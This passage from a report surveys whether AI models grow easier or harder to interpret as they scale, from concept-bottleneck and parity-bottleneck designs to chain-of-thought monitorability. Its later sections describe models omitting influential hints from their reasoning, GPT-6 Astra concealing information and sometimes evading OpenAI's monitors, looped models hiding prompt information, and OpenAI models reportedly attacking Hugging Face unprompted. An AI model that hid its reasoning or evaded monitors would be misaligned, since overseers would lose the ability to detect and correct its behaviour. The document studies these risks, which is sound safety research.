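Ten times the compute lowers the best loss by about 13% for ordinary left-to-right models and 15% for those with concepts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax".

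They plot the losses of all four families against compute but don't quantify the gap at equal compute, which is what the design-cost claim is about. Without that number, readers can't convert the gap into a share of training compute, as they can for weight-sparse models.

### Whether the cost is small and fixed

The fitted loss curves for models with and without concepts have different exponents, so they converge and eventually cross, after which the concept models would be better. Madsen and colleagues give a likely reason why the concept models' curves are steeper. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module takes up a larger share of a smaller model. With a transformer of about 10 million parameters, it makes up 89% of the whole model. Small concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes larger ones seem to improve unusually fast.

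The loss floors are also implausible. For left-to-right models, the floor should reflect how unpredictable the text is, and adding a module can't make the same text more predictable. Yet the estimated floor falls from 1.86 without the module to 1.19 with it. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so these fits can't show how the two kinds of model would compare at much larger scales.

The compute budgets span less than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary models, a 17-fold range, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for the concept models, a 31-fold range. The team's large model, Steerling-8B, used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these budgets. It can be used to check whether the curve for concept models holds at a larger scale, but not to measure the gap between concept and ordinary models at that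 scale, because the team did not train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data.

The fit from small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast for such a large extrapolation, and a simpler fit missed by 0.47, but an error of 0.11 is still large compared with the effect in question. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a difference of that size corresponds to a six- or sevenfold change in compute for an ordinary model with Steerling-8B's compute. The comparison is only rough because diffusion models' losses are measured differently.

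The most informative test removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. With the residual in place, the three parts always add up to h, so the module hardly restricts what the model can compute and should reduce performance only slightly. Without it, every prediction has to come from labelled and unknown concepts. The loss was then higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The team kept the residual because it could not tell how this drop in performance would grow in larger models.

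This result is hard to reconcile with Guide Labs' earlier account. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described interpretability as "a fixed tax" and reported almost identical benchmark results with and without the module. Its formula for the module had no residual.

The extra computation matters less in larger models if the list of concepts stays the same length. The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would account for less than 1% of a frontier model's. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each labelled concept needs two vectors as wide as the residual stream, or 8,192 parameters in Steerling-8B. A million labelled concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model, unless the team compressed them as it did the unknown concepts.

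The compute budgets also leave out labelling the text, which is probably a minor omission. Running the 600-million-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the number used to train Steerling-8B.

This design seems to reduce capability only modestly as long as the residual captures what the concepts miss. The experiment doesn't establish that the reduction is fixed, and a strict version of the bottleneck reduces capability considerably more.

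### Whether larger models became easier to interpret

All four measures of interpretability that Madsen and colleagues tracked improved with compute in both families. The table compares Steerling-8B with two forecasts based on smaller diffusion models. One forecast uses only total compute, and the other treats model size and the amount of text separately.

| Measure | Better when | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
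|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The first three measures are close to what training optimizes. Concept loss and independence loss are training objectives. Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts rather than the residual, and training shrinks the residual directly. Improvement on these measures shows that larger models meet the designers' objectives better. That is useful, since the objectives might have become harder to meet in larger models, but it isn't independent evidence that people understand larger models better.

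Concept loss is also a weak test because nearly all concepts are absent from any one passage. In a held-out sample, the labelling model assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each passage. Predicting that average rate for every concept would give a loss of about 0.0023, so Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects the right concepts.

Concept contribution counts the unknown concepts as well as the labelled ones. In the invented example for "Mary", labelled concepts supplied 1 of the 8 points and unknown concepts 6, which gives a contribution of 87.5%. This is almost exactly Steerling-8B's score, although only 1 of the 8 points came from concepts whose meanings people chose. The labelled share in Steerling-8B may be much larger or smaller than this, but concept contribution doesn't measure that share. Someone also has to name the unknown concepts after training,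 so they present the same difficulties as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Known concept alignment is the most independent measure. Mistral-Small rates how well the tokens that a labelled concept's vector favours match the concept's name. The scaling experiment did not train the models to do well on this, so the rise with scale is evidence in Guide Labs' favour. Steerling-8B scores 3.77, a little below the level at which most of the tokens fit with only minor noise. But this measure would miss cases where a concept's vector favours the right tokens and still becomes active in the wrong passages.

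Larger models detected concepts better and separated k from u more cleanly, while more training text mainly improved alignment. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more capacity to represent concepts separately, and that more text clarifies what each concept means. As with weight-sparse models, how a model gains capability seems to affect how interpretable it is.

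The same post says that Steerling-8B separated its concepts better than predicted. It did do better than the forecast based on compute alone. But the more detailed forecast, which fitted the small diffusion models much better, was 0.62, and the actual figure was worse, at 1.55. The separation also deteriorated within a single training run. Independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third. Further training lowered it, but it almost doubled when the team then taught the model to follow instructions.

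A more practical test is whether people can use the concepts to control the model. The team added a concept's vector to Steerling-8B's layers while it generated text, then had Mistral-Small score the text for the concept and for fluency, each from 0 to 2. Over 72 concepts, the combined score was 1.02, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. After they trained the model to respond to steering, the score rose to 1.15, about the same as prompting had scored before this training.

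All of these measures concern the last step before the logits. The 32 layers below the concept module are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to have made every neuron and attention head understandable. If the model answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the module might show that a concept for Texas contributed, but not how the layers got from Dallas to Texas. The study is therefore evidence against the scaling claim for one part of one kind of model, and the claim remains open for the layers below.

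Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it serves Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. The company has released the model, so other researchers can repeat the measurements on it. Checking the scaling result would take more work, because they would have to train their own matched families of models.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores before and after each model was trained to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

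| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4% | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The six base models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower. After instruction training, the gap with the remaining five grows to 26%. LLaDA, the closest match in design because it is also a diffusion model, scores about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B before instruction training and 21 points higher after.

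Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 comes from mathematics. It scored 44.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while LLaMA 2 scored 13.1%. Without the two mathematics tests, LLaMA 2 has the higher average, at 64.0% to Steerling-8B's 61.8%. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score was 14.0% before a final stage of training with more mathematics and code, so the choice of training text had a large effect.

Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses also have little to do with concepts. During pretraining, its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The team traced the drop to a schedule that masked too much of the text, and the score recovered after they changed the schedule. Steerling-8B shows that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but not how much the module reduces capability.

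### Backpacks and parity bottlenecks

An earlier design avoids a list of concepts by starting from words. Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every token in the vocabulary 16 learned "sense vectors", which stay the same wherever the token appears. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) sets out the formula for the vector o that produces the logits:

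o = the sum of αC over every sense of every token so far

C is a sense vector, and α is a weight of zero or more that depends on the context. "Bat" might have one sense that favours words about sport and another for words about animals, and "baseball" earlier in the text could raise the weight of the sport sense. For the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, the prediction is a sum of 224 terms. Each term has a fixed meaning, so a person could study it once and reuse that interpretation in other contexts.

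However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights, so the reason one sense gets more weight than another stays hidden, like the computation in the layers below Steerling-8B's module. Hewitt and colleagues built Backpacks with 40, 100 and 170 million parameters around transformers with 30, 70 and 124 million. The sense vectors increased the parameter count by between a third and nearly a half, and required extra computation.

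*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* describes a transformer in which the input to every feed-forward layer first passes through a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Storing such a dictionary for each layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction when it needs it. Each feature has a binary number, and the sign of each entry in its direction depends on whether a particular subset of the number's digits contains an even or odd number of ones. This guarantees that the directions barely overlap. With 2,048 dimensions, no two have a dot product above about 0.04.

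The researchers trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with dense models of the same size and almost the same loss. The larger model needed 6.7 times as much text as its dense counterpart and took 1.22 times as long per token, so its training took about 8 times as long overall. The smaller model needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times as long overall. These increases are far smaller than those for weight sparsity, but they would still be prohibitive for a company planning a large training run.

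The true compute overhead is probably somewhat higher, because the dense models used more compute than they needed to reach those losses. The larger one trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a smaller dense model trained on more text could have reached the same loss with roughly 40% less compute.

In return, the features are part of the model's own computation. A feed-forward layer receives only the active features, with no residual term to supply information they leave out. The researchers tested this by editing features to change the model's answers on three tasks. They needed fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders trained on the matching dense models, although the advantage was smaller on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which depend mainly on attention.

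Nobody chooses the meanings of these features in advance, and automated explanations were less accurate for them than for autoencoder features. The attention heads read the ordinary residual stream. When the team added a bottleneck before attention as well, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret.

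## Whether more capable models show more of their reasoning

Weight sparsity and parity bottlenecks make models easier to read but much more expensive to train. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, seemed to escape this trade-off because it raised accuracy and anyone could read it. For several years it gave people their easiest view of how a model reached an answer, although it is not the same as the computation inside the model. By late 2026, the most capable models had started to need less written reasoning.

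### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. Models then answered new problems in the same style. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
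| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps and performed slightly worse than when they answered without them. Larger models performed much better when they wrote out the steps, so capability and readable reasoning increased together.

The steps also helped people find mistakes. One problem was how many six-inch pieces someone can cut from four feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM answered 24, and only its steps showed that it had multiplied 4 by 6 without converting feet to inches. The largest PaLM converted four feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

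Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the steps mattered. When a 137-billion-parameter model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or wrote its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as when it gave only the answer. They also read 50 chains of thought that had led to right answers, and the reasoning was correct in all but two. They called chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer.

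Writing out reasoning helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad where the model writes intermediate results and reads them back. Attention lets later tokens use the vectors of earlier ones, but layer 40's output at one token is available only to layer 41 and above at later tokens. Only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. An ordinary transformer therefore has to write out some of its working when a problem is long enough.

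### Training models to reason

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt, but developers later trained models to reason at length. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, to mid-2023. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual two-stage recipe. The model first learns from long written solutions. It then practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

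Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning easier or harder to read. Training favours text that helps the model reach the answer, so this text should affect the result more than an explanation added for show. But a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't require the text to be complete or clear to a person.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if a reader can learn from it what they need to know about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is about to do harm. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness as the link from the computation to the text, and monitorability as the link from the text to whoever monitors it.

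Faithfulness and monitorability can each occur without the other. A model might write out column-by-column addition but compute the sum another way internally. The text is unfaithful, yet it predicts the answer perfectly. Another model might recommend a supplier and give two true reasons, but omit a third, that the supplier's name came first in the list. Everything it wrote is accurate, but a monitor looking for that bias would miss it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found this second pattern, in which models appear faithful but are hard to monitor because they omit key factors.

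Monitorability is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the true computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. These ratings describe models' ordinary behaviour, not how they behave when trying to conceal something.

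### Whether larger models rely on what they write

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested faithfulness by editing the text and watching the answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
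- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer survives, the model may be ignoring its own steps.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, to see whether the extra computation alone helps.
- They reworded the reasoning, to see whether the exact phrasing carries hidden information.

In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. Its answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% there, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

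The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely reduced it. These results count against both hidden computation and hidden codes, at least in that model.

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often reasoning changed their answers. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning. On addition problems, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier. The researchers suggested choosing a less capable model when faithful explanations matter.

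But reliance is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. On the easiest science questions, the large model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so reasoning could change few of its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that the measure may partly track accuracy. Weak models also tend to favour particular answer letters, which makes them appear to ignore their reasoning. Correcting for this removed most of their apparent unfaithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites some later studies that found lower faithfulness in more accurate models and one that found larger models generally more faithful, and suggests that differences in models and methods may explain the conflict.

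Still, the 2023 result identified something that became important later. A model that can answer without writing has less need to show its working.

### Hints that models leave out

Another test adds a hint to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used this kind of test to show that a reasoning model's chain of thought can leave out the hint that changed its answer.

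*Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one benchmark. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines unfaithfulness without hints, such as when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Reasoning models were again more faithful, but not entirely. Reinforcement learning seems to have made written reasoning more informative at first, while also making models more capable.

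A simple count of how often models mention a hint can mislead, because a model might have reached the same answer without it. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this. First they calculate the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the hint:

R = (accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the hint

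The score is the share of correct answers in which a monitor sees the model relying on the hint, divided by R and capped at 1. If a model is right 40% of the time alone and 80% with the hint, R is 0.5, so a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers gives a score of 0.6. Because the score depends only on how many correct answers are flagged, a monitor that flagged the wrong half of them would still give a score of 1.

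### The decline in 2026

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers defined monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions. The evidence was still fairly reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control their written reasoning when asked.

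The evidence changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from Sol, because Astra reveals less when it misbehaves. OpenAI based its concern mainly on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and those tests don't show how often Astra conceals anything in ordinary use.

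Sebastian Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) gives a harmless explanation for shorter reasoning. According to the Chinese translation published by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), he argues that stronger models write less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but Sol is not generally considered less interpretable for that reason.

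Shorter text probably doesn't fully explain the drop in monitorability, though. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". OpenAI also described the set of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning as "greatly expanded", according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

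OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing. Some architectural changes also improved this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without writing, and urged every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

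This is the closest link yet between capability and reduced readability, because loss is the usual measure of capability, but the link is indirect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies. Every ordinary transformer also has some limit on what it can do in one pass. Lower loss seems to raise that limit, so monitors lose access to the reasoning on easier problems first.

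Most people outside the developers can't follow the trend closely because they don't see the full text of the models' reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the reasoning itself. Google shows the reasoning in one of its consoles but not through its API.

### Reasoning inside the layers

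Developers can also raise the limit directly by letting a model compute for longer between tokens. A *looped* transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before choosing each token. If L layers run T times, the model has an effective depth of L × T but only the parameters of L layers. Wang and colleagues cite Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter ByteDance model whose 48 layers run four times, for an effective depth of 192. Some designs loop only some of their layers. A model with 10 layers that run once and 20 that run three times would have an effective depth of 70.

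Looping mainly saves memory. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), Google's *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that a looped model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one of the same effective depth on many reasoning tasks. Four passes take about four times as much computation per token as one, so looping reduces total computation only if the model then needs far fewer tokens or replaces a larger model.

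A more radical approach has the model feed a hidden vector back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 entries, so a vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. The reader would have no text for those steps and would have to study the model's internals, with all the difficulties of analyzing features and circuits. A looped model still produces text, but it can do more computation between one word and the next.

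Wang and colleagues measured the effect of extra loops by running two small Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. They used eight kinds of task, each with information in the prompt that affected the answer, and also told the models not to mention that information. Under that instruction, going from four loops to eight lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score for written reasoning from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on most tasks was about the same regardless of the number of loops, so in this experiment the extra loops hid more of the reasoning without making the models noticeably more capable.

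The researchers compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training data and methods, but it suggests that looping alone doesn't determine how much of its reasoning a model shows.

As far as is publicly known, looping was still uncommon in late 2026. The open looped models are few and small, and most weren't trained to reason. Astra is the important exception. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI used looping in part of the model to make it more efficient. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and Pachocki said OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, were at most twice as deep as GPT-4. He expects monitoring to get harder for reasons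 that don't depend on architecture, which fits the finding about perplexity. Models that reason mainly in hidden vectors seem to be confined to research.

Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about its successors, because OpenAI's decision might make the technique normal and lead competitors to take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that incidents would become harder to investigate. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions to do so, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

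### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

A developer that wants to keep readable reasoning can avoid deep loops and give up whatever efficiency they offer, but this is hard to do alone if competitors use them. In their paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, this takes the form of a report to the European Commission's AI Office. Reporting reveals a loss of monitorability but doesn't make up for the efficiency a developer gives up to prevent it.

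Another possibility is to run a weaker model for longer, in line with Lanham and colleagues' advice. The figures for GPT-5.6 give a rough idea of the cost. If Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for the same work, it costs more whenever its price per token is over 56% of Sol's. It also takes longer unless it writes proportionally faster. A cheap enough small model could save money, but only on tasks it can do. On the hardest tasks, this approach gives up the capability that the stronger model would have added. Longer reasoning text also isn't guaranteed to be a more faithful account.

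Developers might also train for readability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model answers yes and no equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the text lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

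The method needs no monitor during training, so it avoids the risk that a model trained to satisfy a monitor will learn to hide things from it. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from unaltered models. Mutual information doesn't by itself require plain language, since a private code could be just as informative. The experiments show that developers can recover some lost monitorability, but they don't yet show how much capability a frontier model would have to lose to stay monitorable.
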